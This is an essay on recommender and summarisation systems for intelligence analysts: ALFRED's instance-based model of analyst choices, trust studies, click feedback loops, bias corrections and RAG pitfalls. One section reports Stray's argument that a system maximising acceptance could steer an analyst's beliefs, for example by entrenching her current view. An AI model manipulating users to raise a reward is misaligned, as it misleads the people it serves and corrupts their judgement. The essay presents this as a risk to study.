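ALFRED extracts keywords from the PIR, searches a collection of documents for them and shows the eight highest-ranked articles as cards. Each card gives the source, the date and part of the title and text. The analyst can open a card to read the whole article, where the software highlights keywords and organisation names. A thumbs-up saves the article to the PIR and a thumbs-down rejects it. She can also do neither and press "Recommend New Articles", which brings up eight more. The researchers take this to mean that she chose to ignore any articles she left untouched. At eight articles a screen, the Maren analyst would need about six screens for the top 50 articles and 25 screens for the top 200.

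Ignoring an article is an ambiguous signal. She may think it irrelevant, or have read it elsewhere, or have run out of time.

To find out what people look at on a card, the researchers held a one-hour walkthrough with two people who had never used ALFRED. The new version existed only as PowerPoint slides, so the participants said what they would click and a researcher moved to the matching slide. The participants judged four good recommendations and two poor ones by date, title, source and author, by how well the title fitted the PIR, and by keywords in the title and text. They tended to open the good articles before deciding and to reject the poor ones without opening them.

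After a two-day design workshop, the team added two features and tested them with two volunteers. "Tell Us Why" lets the analyst give reasons for accepting or rejecting an article: the trustworthiness or familiarity of the source, the date, the relevance of the title or content, readability, or "other". "Why Was This Recommended?" lists the keywords that led to the recommendation. The volunteers expected this feature to affect their search in different ways, so the team expanded it. It now shows the keywords from the PIR and suggests new ones, and adding a keyword changes the search.

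That change may help more than all the learning described below, because ALFRED can only learn to sort articles that its keyword search has found. Adding "quay" to the keywords would make the notice about Quay 4 much more likely to reach the analyst. Giving any number of opinion columns a thumbs-down would not have the same effect.

A new PIR has no history of choices, so ALFRED starts with a "test set" of eight articles. The analyst must first accept a fixed number of them, three in the published example, while the reject buttons are disabled. She then rejects articles in a separate step. This gives the model examples of both choices, but some may be mislabelled. If 80% of the articles are relevant, as in the Maren top 50, a set of eight contains only one or two irrelevant ones, so an analyst who had to reject three would have to reject at least one relevant article. Chaparro Osman and colleagues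 don't say how many rejections ALFRED requires, but any fixed quota can cause this problem.

### The model of the analyst

For each recommended article, a model predicts whether this particular analyst will accept, reject or ignore it. In the published example, the scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. When she acts, the software sends her choice back to the model, which uses it in later predictions. The software also sends back any reasons she gives in "Tell Us Why", which the model uses to adjust the weight it puts on factors such as the source and the date.

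The model comes from the Dynamic Decision Making Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and applies instance-based learning theory, which Cleotilde Gonzalez and two colleagues published in 2003. According to the theory, people decide by recalling similar situations and how those turned out. Researchers first tested it on a simulated water purification plant and have since used it to model cyber defence and the detection of phishing emails. *SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) contrasts such models with machine learning that requires large training sets. Needing less training data is an advantage for a staff with one analyst and a question that lasts 30 days.

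The theory stores each experience as an "instance", which consists of a situation, an action and an outcome. Chaparro Osman and colleagues print no equations, but Nguyen and colleagues give the standard ones. The first calculates an instance's activation, or how readily it comes to mind:

Aᵢ = ln[Σ (t − t′)^(−d)] + α × Σ Simⱼ + σ × ln[(1 − ξ) ÷ ξ]

The first term reflects how recently and how often the instance occurred, where t is the present time, t′ is each earlier time it occurred, and d is the rate at which memories fade. The second term adds up the similarity between the new situation and the stored one, attribute by attribute, and α sets how much similarity counts. The third term is random noise, where ξ is a random number between 0 and 1 and σ sets the amount of noise.

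The second equation turns activations into probabilities of retrieval:

Pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ e^(Aₖ ÷ τ)

The sum runs over all the instances in competition. With a low value of τ, called the temperature, the most active instance dominates, while a high value makes the probabilities more equal. The third equation gives the "blended value" of an option, which is the average of the past outcomes *x*, weighted by how likely each is to come to mind:

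V = Σ Pᵢ × xᵢ

Suppose the Maren analyst accepted an article like the new one at the last step and rejected another like it four steps ago. Count acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, leave out the noise, and set d to 0.5 and τ to 1. The two articles are equally similar to the new one, so the similarity terms cancel. The acceptance has an activation of ln(1^−0.5), which is 0, and the rejection has an activation of ln(4^−0.5), which is −0.69. Raising *e* to those powers gives weights of 1 and 0.5. The probability of recalling the acceptance is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. The blended value is also two-thirds, which the model can treat as a 67% chance that she will accept the new article.

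If she had also rejected a similar article nine steps ago, that would add 0.33 to the weight of the rejections, and the chance of acceptance would fall to 55%. Similarity can matter just as much. With only the original two articles and α at 0.75, if just the rejected one came from the same newspaper as the new article, the matching source would raise the weight of the rejection from 0.5 to 1.06, and the chance of acceptance would fall to 49%.

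The predicted chance of acceptance also depends on the temperature, τ. Nguyen and colleagues note that modellers often set τ to σ × √2. In the one published test of ALFRED's predictions, σ was 0.25, which would make τ about 0.35. With that τ, the original two memories give an 88% chance of acceptance instead of 67%, even though the analyst's behaviour is the same.

The three scores in ALFRED need one more step, because the separate blended values for accepting, rejecting and ignoring an article need not add up to 1. Chaparro Osman and colleagues don't explain how they calculate the scores. They may apply a formula like the second equation to the three values, as *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) does to predict people's choices. It is also unclear whether the scores affect the order of the list. ALFRED ranks articles by relevance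 to the PIR and saves the predictions for use in later recommendations, but Chaparro Osman and colleagues don't specify how it uses them. If a high chance of acceptance moves an article up the list, the analyst's past choices affect what she can choose next, creating a feedback loop.

The fading of memories is useful because analysts' criteria change as they read. A rejection from 100 articles ago has a weight of 0.1, so an acceptance at the last step counts ten times as much. Once the Maren analyst realises why the cancelled festival matters, her new choices will soon count for more than Monday's.

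### How accurate the predictions were

In *Using Cognitive Models to Develop Digital Twin Synthetic Known User Personas*, Reinert, Prebot and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a model could predict what ALFRED's users would do. The team, from Aptima and Carnegie Mellon, mainly wanted artificial users for testing software, because intelligence analysts are hard to recruit. Three people from Aptima each played a type of user and responded to 280 recommendations about internet-connected household devices and their security. The "Disuser" was supposed to neglect one of the buttons. The "Feature Abuser" used the thumbs-up for something other than its purpose, such as saving articles. The "Early Terminator" stopped responding after reaching a goal, such as 50 accepted articles.

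The model went through each person's recommendations in order, predicting each response before it received the real one. The researchers ran it 100 times for each person and compared the results with random guessing among three actions, which would be right 33% of the time. Always guessing the person's most common action is a harder baseline to beat. The last column below gives the score for that baseline, counting every article without a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as ignored.

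| Persona | Accepted | Rejected | Ignored | Model's accuracy | Always guessing the commonest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disuser | 47 | 226 | 7 | 79% | 81% |
| Feature Abuser | 155 | 10 | 115 | 68% | 55% |
| Early Terminator | 51 | 33 | 196 | 56% | 70% |

The model clearly did better than the simple rule for one persona, about equally well for another and clearly worse for the third. The comparison slightly favors the rule, since nobody knows at the start which action will be most common. Even so, 79% accuracy for a persona who rejected four articles in five is poor evidence that the model had captured how she judged them, because always predicting rejection would be right about 80% of the time.

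Reinert and colleagues conclude that one person's record is enough to generate artificial users who are statistically similar to that person. But the 100 runs for each persona differ only because of random noise in the model, so they can't be used to estimate how much real analysts differ from one another.

The model also had little information about the articles. It compared them by source and date, among other attributes, and by the fraction of the PIR's words that appeared in the title and in the text. It had no measure of meaning, so, like BM25, it would have trouble telling the notice about Quay 4 from the football report. If the same local website published both on the same day, rejecting the football report would lower the notice's predicted chance of acceptance. The theory allows a designer to measure similarity with embeddings instead.

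### Asking for reasons when a prediction fails

ALFRED uses its predictions to decide when to interrupt the analyst. If she does something the model did not predict, "Tell Us Why" opens automatically. Otherwise it stays closed unless she opens it. Chaparro Osman and colleagues wanted to avoid frequent prompts that users would learn to dismiss. They compare the interruption to the point in a conversation when two people realise they are discussing different things and stop to clear it up.

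Whether the design achieves this depends on how often the model is wrong. With the accuracies that Reinert and colleagues measured, it would be wrong about 21% to 44% of the time. Interrupting after every mistake would mean roughly two to four prompts on each screen of eight articles, which is a lot for an analyst preparing a briefing. Real analysts may be easier to predict than people playing awkward users, and the reasons they give may improve the model. But some mistakes are unavoidable. When the scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, acceptance is the best prediction, and by the model's own estimate it will be wrong half the time. A sensible rule would be to prompt analysts only when they make a choice that the model scored as very unlikely, say below 0.1. Chaparro Osman and colleagues don't specify a threshold.

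An unexpected choice may also be simple inconsistency. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes in a project outline that intelligence analysts often depart from their own earlier decisions and from rules they claim to follow. If the Maren analyst accepts a haulage notice in the morning and rejects a similar one at the end of a night shift, the system will prompt her to explain a choice that fatigue may have caused, and the model will treat her answer as a preference.

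The more serious weakness is that the prompt depends on whether the analyst is predictable, not whether she is right. Suppose she rejects every port notice because she thinks missile deployments have nothing to do with fish traders. The model soon predicts her rejections correctly, so "Tell Us Why" never opens. She would get more prompts if she were inconsistent. Chaparro Osman and colleagues accept that "the user may not always be right", but the prompt can't detect when she is wrong.

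### Good and bad versions of the same system

The main completed experiment compared two versions of ALFRED. Six people played an intelligence analyst working on the question of how fast ownership of the household devices would grow in the United States and whether there were large-scale ways to protect them from foreign adversaries. The version the researchers called competent recommended articles with many keywords about such devices, and the version they called incompetent recommended articles with few. Each participant reviewed 72 articles in each version and answered questions about their trust after every 24. Three participants started with the competent version and three with the incompetent one. The software recorded 33 kinds of behaviour. The researchers expected nine of these to be related to trust, including opening, saving, accepting and rejecting articles.

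Decisions took an average of 17 to 19 seconds in both versions, with no significant difference, although the researchers had expected people to reject articles faster in the bad version. Six people are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the averages are close. In interviews, four participants said they had spent less time reviewing articles in the bad version. They either misremembered or meant the time they spent reading opened articles, not the time they took to decide.

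Eighteen seconds is too short to read a whole news article. At that speed, the Maren analyst would get through the top 200 in an hour instead of six hours and 40 minutes, but mostly by judging titles and snippets. A recommender trained on those decisions would mainly learn what makes a card attractive. It might therefore rank the port authority's notice low, because the notice would probably look dull on a card.

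Average trust rose and fell with the quality of the version, and the falls were larger than the rises. Among those who began with the good version, trust was stable after about 25 articles, while among those who began with the bad one it went up and down. The researchers suggest that users may find it much harder to develop accurate trust in a system that starts badly. That is plausible, and a good reason to get the first screen right, but only three people used the versions in each order. The study also can't show when trust settled. The team asked about it every 24 articles, because earlier research had found that it settles after about that many, so the answers can show only that trust changed little after the first questionnaire.

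Participants rated the good version higher on five aspects of analytical rigour, including relevance, verifying the validity of sources and understanding their stance, even though the researchers had varied only the density of keywords. Participants probably formed a general impression of the system and applied it to every rating. If so, a recommender that finds articles on the right subject may also get credit for checking sources, which it hasn't done.

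The paper also states that "4 of the 5" users correctly recognised which version was competent, but six took part, and the paper doesn't account for the sixth.

The choice of question and the definition of competence limit what the experiment can show about real intelligence work. The participants had no commander waiting for an answer and no date after which it would be useless, so in doctrinal terms they were answering a research question. The experiment also defined competence by keyword density, which is a poor substitute for relevance, so a version that recommended the notice about Quay 4 would have counted as incompetent.

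### Reading trust from clicks

Chaparro Osman and colleagues observed that people with high trust in the recommendations and people with low trust could behave alike, which makes it hard to infer trust from behaviour. Both made decisions without opening the article. Those with high trust assumed the recommendation was good, while those with low trust no longer thought the recommendations were worth their time. Software that counted unopened articles would put both in the same group, even though people with high trust may need a warning and people with low trust may need better recommendations.

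An analyst's decisions to accept or reject articles give some indication of trust. In the interviews, people described accepting articles on the title alone in the good version and rejecting more of them in the bad one. A designer could treat unopened acceptances as a sign of trust and unopened rejections as a sign of distrust, but both also depend on the quality of the articles. In the first walkthrough, people rejected poor articles unopened because the titles were irrelevant, and an analyst who trusted the system completely would do the same. To separate trust from the quality of the list, the software would need an independent measure of that quality, which it could also use to improve the list.

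Behaviour can still provide evidence of trust. In an experiment by Hartzler, a scientist at the defence contractor CAE USA, behaviours that indicate high trust were more common when participants reported high trust. This is compatible with the ALFRED finding, because behaviour can reflect trust on average across many decisions while any single decision remains ambiguous. A system that interrupts after particular decisions needs to interpret each one correctly.

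Instance-based models have done better where the task has a definite answer. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, modelled people who could use an automated assistant for a visual search on a drone operator's display. The model closely matched how often people relied on the assistant, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was similar to their ratings. The target in a visual search is either there or not, whereas the value of an article about a railway delay may become clear only two weeks later, if at all.

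*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) avoids the difficulty by defining trust as the probability that a person will follow the AI's recommendation, and uses "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. This simplifies the mathematics and is reasonable when the only aim is to predict a decision. It would be misleading for ALFRED, because an analyst who accepts the top articles unread for lack of time would count as trusting the system, whatever she thinks of it.

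*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) compares the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and the final decision with an estimate of the correct answer, and uses the comparison to indicate which opinion deserves trust. ALFRED has no equivalent comparison. Its researchers describe the prompts as "trust calibration", but trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs, and the prompts make the model's predictions match the analyst's habits more closely. An analyst could be satisfied with the result and still miss every article about the railway.

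### The final test and TRUST'M

In the last ALFRED study, volunteers went through 13 sets of eight articles, or 104 in all, with both the predictions and the automatic prompts switched on. They answered a few questions about trust after every set, so that changes in trust could be tracked much more precisely than on the earlier schedule. Data collection was still under way when the paper appeared, and its authors called the results promising without reporting any. The published studies therefore don't show that the learning or the prompts improved anyone's list or answer.

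Aptima has also announced a successor, TRUST'M (Trust Resilience in User-System Team Modeling). It developed the system with Gonzalez's group under a $1 million award from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation programme, which it says it has completed. According to the announcement, TRUST'M would estimate the analyst's trust in ALFRED from her behaviour, compare it with ALFRED's actual competence, and change ALFRED's behaviour to bring the two closer together. The announcement mostly describes what the system will do "when fully instantiated". As of October 2026, neither Aptima nor Carnegie Mellon appears to have published results from TRUST'M or from the final ALFRED test. A later Aptima paper in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers how simulated people could help researchers to study trust in human-AI teams.

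TRUST'M is closer than ALFRED to calibrated trust in the proper sense, because it would take the system's real performance into account. That requires a measure of performance that doesn't come from the analyst's own clicks. None of the ALFRED studies reports how many relevant articles the users never saw, so even the "competent" version might have missed most of them. It is also unclear how such a system should reduce trust that is too high. Showing an analyst worse articles would probably work, but it would waste her time and might make her miss the one that mattered. It would be safer to tell her plainly that this week's search found nothing on the launch sites.

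The tests also need real analysts. Volunteers can show that a button is confusing, but they have no professional habits for the software to learn and nothing at stake if the answer is wrong. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, an American research centre, began to address this need with *Communicating Trust in Recommended Articles to Analysts* (2025), a project that interviews analysts about how they perceive trust in recommendations and how a design might convey it.

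Chaparro Osman and colleagues propose to deal with mistaken users by modelling an ideal analyst, based on the same five aspects of rigour that their participants rated. The software would prompt users to look more widely when their search fell short of the ideal. It could remind the Maren analyst, for example, that she has accepted 30 articles about the port and none about whether the missile units are still at their home bases. A staff could provide the same reminder by counting the accepted articles under each SIR, without modelling an analyst.

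## Bias that builds up when a system learns from clicks

An analyst can accept only the articles that a recommender lists, which can bias what it learns from her choices. Suppose the Maren analyst's first list has many articles about the port and few about the railway. She accepts several port articles, and the software treats this as evidence that she wants more of them. Next week's list has fewer railway articles, so she has fewer chances to accept one, and the list after that has fewer still. This feedback loop can occur even if she would have found the railway articles just as useful.

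### Why clicks are poor evidence of relevance

Like the systems in TREC's adaptive filtering task, a recommender that learns only from clicks gets no evidence about articles it doesn't show, so it will tend to leave them out again. This is called exposure bias, and it affects whole subjects as well as single articles.

Position bias affects the articles that do reach the list. People click articles near the top partly because of their position. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximated the effect seen in real click data in a simulation described below, multiplying an item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n is its place on the list. If clicks fell off at that rate, an article in tenth place would get 16% of the clicks that it would get in first place. A ranker that used those clicks without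 correcting for position would keep it in tenth place. Position bias also affects the untouched cards that ALFRED counts as ignored.

Analysts also click on articles that fit what they already believe. If the Maren analyst thinks Arvenia is preparing the port, she may accept a report of a closed quay and dismiss an army newspaper's report that the missile units are on exercise in another district. She saw both articles, so neither exposure nor position explains the difference. This bias is the hardest to correct because it looks the same on the screen as good judgement.

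### How a small lead grows

A toy example shows how quickly a loop can act. Suppose articles about the port and articles about the railway are equally relevant, but the port starts with 55% of the list and the railway with 45%. The analyst has no preference, so her clicks divide in the same proportion. If the ranker then allots places according to the square of past clicks, the port's next share is:

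s′ = s² ÷ [s² + (1 − s)²]

With s at 0.55, this gives 0.3025 ÷ (0.3025 + 0.2025), or 60%. Repeating the calculation gives the first row below. The second row shows the results for a ranker that allots places in proportion to clicks.

| Port's share of the list | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of past clicks | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| Simple proportion | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

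Squaring the clicks would cut the railway from nine places to one in four rounds on a list of 20 articles, although nobody preferred the port. A loop can therefore turn a small head start into a large bias, but only if the ranker responds to clicks more than proportionally. The bias grows much more slowly with a weaker response. If the ranker raised clicks to the power of 1.1 instead of 2, the port would have only 57% of the places after four rounds and would need about 29 rounds to reach 96%.

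The example doesn't show that real recommenders behave like this, because few of them use squaring and the calculation leaves out new articles, chance and any change of mind by the analyst. But sorting by clicks can have a similar effect when there is position bias, because an article with a slight lead moves up to a place where it collects more clicks. Even simple proportion holds the share at 55% only on average. With just 20 clicks a round, the actual share would drift randomly, and a line of reporting that happened to get no clicks would disappear.

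### Stray's analysis of intelligence work

*The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) examines what such loops could do to intelligence analysis. It draws on research into other recommenders and reports no test with analysts. Stray considers position bias fairly tractable, because designers can estimate how often people would click an article regardless of its position in the list. He also considers popularity bias fairly tractable. This bias arises when colleagues' clicks push an article up everybody's list, until a whole community of analysts is reading the same report.

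Stray is more worried that clicks don't measure value. What the analyst reads affects her beliefs, which in turn affect what she clicks. A system built to maximise acceptance can exploit this. If port articles make her more likely to accept more of them, showing them raises the acceptance rate now and later, whether or not Arvenia is moving any missiles. Even if every article were true, the selection would still mislead her. Stray suggests that a capable system might also learn less obvious tactics, such as entrenching her current view by showing her articles she strongly disagrees with.

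The risk is greatest with systems that plan several steps ahead, including those trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to maximize its reward over time. A word-matching formula can't plan ahead. Stray also concedes that nobody yet knows how much real recommenders shift people's preferences, so the "lying" in his title is more a warning about future systems than a finding about present ones.

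Collection can create a second feedback loop, because analysts help to decide what their organisation gathers. Stray quotes Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Pillar said that policymakers kept urging the agencies to look into certain subjects, and the volume of reporting that resulted made those subjects seem a bigger problem than they were. A recommender could have a similar effect without any political pressure. After a month of port articles, the Maren analyst may ask for more sources on the port. The next 10,000 articles will then contain more port news, and even an unbiased ranking will show her more of it. This loop is slower than the first, but a better ranker can't undo it because the bias is in what was collected.

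#### The remedies Stray considers

One remedy is a diversification algorithm such as maximal marginal relevance. Stray objects that these algorithms measure similarity of content, which has little to do with the principles of analysis. For example, adding a recipe from Maren would make the list more varied but wouldn't give the analyst a rival explanation for the closed quay.

User controls could let an analyst ask for a wider range of sources, a longer period or evidence against her current answer. However, few people adjust the controls on real recommenders. She would also have to notice the bias first, which is hard if her beliefs have shifted along with her reading.

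Surveys provide information that clicks don't, for instance whether an article was worth the reader's time, but they are slow and mostly describe average users. YouTube and Facebook therefore train models to predict how each user would answer and use the predictions in ranking. An intelligence service could train a similar model on a small number of careful ratings, and it would also benefit analysts whose own lists had not been rated.

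Stray proposes adapting an existing tool for those ratings, such as the IC Rating Scale, which people use to judge whether an intelligence report meets the US intelligence community's analytic standards. Reviewers would score a sample of the recommender's output, and designers would compare the scores before and after each change to the system. He leaves several questions open, including who would do the rating and whether they should rate single articles, whole lists or a longer period of use. Reviewers have biases too, so he thinks the method could make a system as unbiased as a careful analyst but no more so.

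This is the most promising of his proposals, because the ratings needn't come from the person whose clicks shaped the list. But the scale is meant for finished reports. A reviewer who saw only the Maren list might rate every article highly and not realise that the railway was missing. Reviewers would therefore also need the requirement and its SIRs.

### What simulations have found

Most of the evidence about feedback loops comes from simulation, because a real trial would have to expose people to several competing recommenders for months. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. At every step, each user picked one item based on its appeal and its place on the list, and ten new items arrived. They compared four ordinary recommenders with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that ranked them by how much each user would value them.

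When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users' choices converged slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With retraining at every step, the convergence kept growing without making users better off. The users whose behaviour converged most tended to get the least value from their choices. Because users' preferences were fixed, the feedback loop must have caused the convergence without changing anyone's beliefs. Among the four ordinary recommenders, the one that matched item attributes made users as a whole least alike, which is mildly encouraging for systems that rank by the text of a PIR.

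*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates recommendations to a user whose interests can change. At each of 5,000 steps, the simulated user was shown five of 100 items, and each click or failure to click slightly changed the user's interest in that item. Four of the five recommenders tested soon narrowed their recommendations to five items. The fifth, which chose at random, did not, but the user's interests still drifted under it, though much more slowly. Much of this follows from the simulation's assumptions. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, interest in an item shown endlessly will drift without limit, but they don't show that real people's interests behave that way.

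Their results on remedies are more useful. Adding a lot of random noise to the scores slowed the narrowing, but adding a little sped it up, because it helped the software find by chance the items that reinforced themselves fastest. A steady supply of new items could stop the drift for recommenders that explored enough. Thousands of new articles arrive every week, but the "items" in the model can also be categories. The Maren analyst has the same few lines of reporting every week, so new articles won't protect her if they are all about the port.

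#### Recommenders built on language models

Newer simulations test whether language models make the loop better or worse. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to simulate thousands of Amazon shoppers over 15 rounds of choosing and retraining. It compared two conventional recommenders with two generative ones, which produce a code for the next item piece by piece instead of scoring every item. With office products, any two shoppers' lists of five ended up sharing an average of 6% to 11% of their combined items under the generative systems and 14% to 22% under the conventional ones. With toys, one generative system finished with the least overlap of the four and the other with the most. The simulated shoppers had to pick one of the five items each round, so the systems never received the warning that a real analyst could give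 by rejecting all five.

In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) found more serious problems when an LLM supplied part of the training data. They retrained recommenders over five periods, treating every recommended item as one the user had chosen. The bias towards popular items generally grew. On film data, the distance between two groups of users in one system's internal map rose from 3.73 to 9.29, while a conventional recommender showed much weaker separation or none. An LLM that wrote user profiles gave the wrong occupation for 93% of users and described many of them as film critics, an occupation that doesn't exist in the data. An LLM that generated recommendations directly made up 4% to 13% of the titles.

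The researchers call this a stress test, and the invented titles came from a small model released in 2022, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. Staff can also catch invented titles by checking every recommended article against their database. A wrong profile is harder to catch. If an LLM wrongly described the Maren analyst as a specialist in port security, the description could shape her lists for weeks, and her clicks on those lists would seem to confirm it.

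Simulations also disagree about whether individuals' choices narrow. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found that the feedback loop made each shopper's purchases more diverse but concentrated total demand on a few popular products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) separates the effect of more people following recommendations from the effect of time. When the share of choices that followed recommendations stayed fixed, each person's choices became less diverse over time with every recommender and dataset. To measure narrowing, a staff should therefore follow the same analysts over time, as well as comparing them with colleagues who don't use the system.

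### Whether real platforms narrow as much

Studies of consumer platforms often find weaker effects than the simulations suggest. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One account then continued through that person's history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had chosen, especially when the person was among the heaviest viewers of far-right material. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos, but they persisted longer on the homepage.

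*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that imitated YouTube. In the main design, some participants got three out of four suggestions from the same political side as the last video, while others got an even split. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out slower effects. Chaney and Stewart worked on both this study and the 2017 simulation.

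These studies are a good reason not to assume that every recommender locks its users into a narrow range of material. They are much weaker evidence about a team of three analysts, and no published study appears to have measured narrowing in such a team. YouTube has data from billions of people, so one viewer's week of unusual clicks has little effect on how it recommends a video, whereas one analyst's unusual week may be a third of the team's data. The researchers could also switch the YouTube accounts to moderate videos whenever they wanted, but an analyst can't click on railway articles that have dropped off her list.

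The outcomes also differ. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on gun control and the minimum wage, on which many people have long-settled views. Political moderates did respond to the video they happened to see first, and an analyst who starts work on Maren with no settled view may be more like them. A loop can also do harm without changing her opinion, by hiding an article that should have changed it.

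Some features of intelligence work tend to counter this bias. The written requirement gives the software a measure of relevance that doesn't depend on clicks, and analysts have a professional duty to look for contrary evidence. How much these help is unknown, so a staff should assume that the feedback loop exists and record enough data to detect it.

### Correcting for position

The standard correction for position bias is inverse propensity weighting, which Joachims and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, applied to rankers that learn from clicks. The propensity *p* is the chance that the user looks at an article in a given place. The method divides every click by the propensity of the place where it happened:

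estimated relevance = (1 ÷ N) × Σ cᵢ ÷ pᵢ

N is the number of times the software displayed the article, and cᵢ is 1 if the user clicked it on the i-th occasion and 0 if not. If *r* is the chance that she clicks the article once she has looked at it, the chance of a click is *p* × *r*, and dividing by *p* gives *r*.

Suppose a system with many users displays two articles 100 times each. One appears in first place and gets 40 clicks, and the other appears in tenth place and gets eight. If the propensity of place n is n^(−0.8), first place has a propensity of 1 and tenth place about 0.16. Each article's score is its clicks divided by its propensity, then by its 100 displays. The article in first place scores 0.40. The eight clicks in tenth place count as about 50, which gives that article a score of 0.50, so it is probably the better one.

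According to *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020), a ranker trained this way converges to the one that true relevance labels would have produced. The method also works when queries don't repeat, which suits analysts whose requirements keep changing. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting made simulated users better off and their behaviour less uniform.

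Convergence takes a lot of clicks, though. At the rate above, a click in 50th place counts 23 times as much as one in first place, so on a team of three analysts, a single accidental click could distort the next list. Designers can cap the weights, but that brings back some of the bias. Stray expects methods from other fields to deal adequately with position bias, which may be too optimistic for a team this small. On a screen of eight cards, shuffling the order would be simpler and need no weights.

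The formula also assumes that a user either looks at an article or doesn't, and that if she looks, whether she clicks shows whether it is relevant, as *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains. An analyst who rejects whatever contradicts her view breaks that assumption, and weighting her clicks will reproduce her prejudice. The method also can't correct for articles that had no chance of appearing, because it would have to divide by their propensity, which is zero.

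### Reserving places on the list

The software can reserve a few places for articles that its ranking would leave out, so that every article has some chance of being shown. Choosing at random from everything outside the top 50 would achieve little in the Maren case, because only 60 of those 9,950 articles are relevant. Five random places a week would turn up one relevant article about every 33 weeks, long after the commander had chosen a route.

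Drawing the five from ranks 51 to 200 works much better. Those 150 articles include 20 relevant ones, so the five places would yield an average of two relevant articles every three weeks. If the staff adds these places to the list instead of replacing others, the analyst has ten more minutes of reading a week. Each of the 150 articles has a known chance of appearing, 1 in 30, so the software can weight the analyst's response accordingly. It needs to log that chance and the article's place in the list when the article appears. Articles below rank 200 still have no chance of appearing, so the staff should occasionally sample them too, mainly to estimate what the system misses.

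Other places can go to contrary items, articles that would count against the answer the analyst currently favours. For Maren, the software could fill two places from the SIR about whether the missile units are still at their home bases. This addresses her tendency to accept what fits her view, which random selection does only by luck. Somebody must have written down what would count against a move, but a staff that follows doctrine has already done so in its indicators. Maren may reject most of these articles, often rightly, but the software should keep filling the places. If her rejections could close them, the places would become part of the same loop.

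## Summaries, drafted answers and search agents

With a ranked list, the analyst still has to read the articles. Many newer systems use an LLM to summarize the articles or write a direct answer to the requirement. The Maren analyst would then get a few paragraphs with references instead of 50 headlines.

Martin argues in *AI and Expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, that intelligence work is already a form of delegation. Military planners can't observe an enemy's missiles firsthand, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe them and interpret the results. An analyst who uses a generated answer in turn delegates her reading to software. A bad summary may include something that no article contains, whereas a bad ranked list wastes her time or makes her miss articles, but whatever she opens is still the original.

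### How software turns articles into an answer

The usual method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a collection, selects passages from the results, and gives them to an LLM with instructions to answer the question from those passages and cite them. The search uses the ranking methods described earlier and has the same faults. If the search misses the haulage permit, the answer will omit it too, and the fluent text will give the reader no sign that anything is missing.

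Selecting passages narrows the material much more than ranking does. Some systems keep only five passages for each question, so their answer about Maren could draw on at most five of the 100 relevant articles, a recall of 5%, compared with 40% for the list of 50. Running a separate query for each of the staff's four SIRs would raise the limit to 20%.

A passage can also omit a caveat that appears elsewhere in the article. For example, an army newspaper might report that the missile units are on exercise in another district, and add nine paragraphs later that they will leave for the coast on the 20th. If the software selects only the opening, the LLM can summarise it accurately and still mislead the analyst.

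When the LLM then writes the answer, it may add an unsupported statement, such as "The port authority has closed Quay 4 to make room for military vehicles," when the notice announces the closure but gives no reason. It may also drop a qualification, for example by reporting that a resident saw a launcher when he said only that he "thought" he saw one.

Small changes in grammar can do similar damage. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a generated summary of a Russian missile attack on Dnipro. The summary lists "a 15-year old girl, Kyrylo Tymoshenko" among the dead. Tymoshenko was a man and a senior official in the Ukrainian president's office, and the original article was probably quoting him on the number of deaths. The paper uses the summary to illustrate a different point and doesn't mention the mistake.

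Citations are supposed to let the reader catch such errors, but a citation can be real and relevant without supporting the sentence it follows. If the sentence about military vehicles cites the port notice, the analyst who clicks on it will find Quay 4, the right dates and the word "closed". The missing reason is harder to spot than a dead link, and she may be less likely to check a sentence that has a citation.

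Statements about absence are even harder to check. No single article can support a claim such as "There are no reports of activity at the launch sites." The claim depends on what the software searched for and how many results it processed, and a citation doesn't record either of these.

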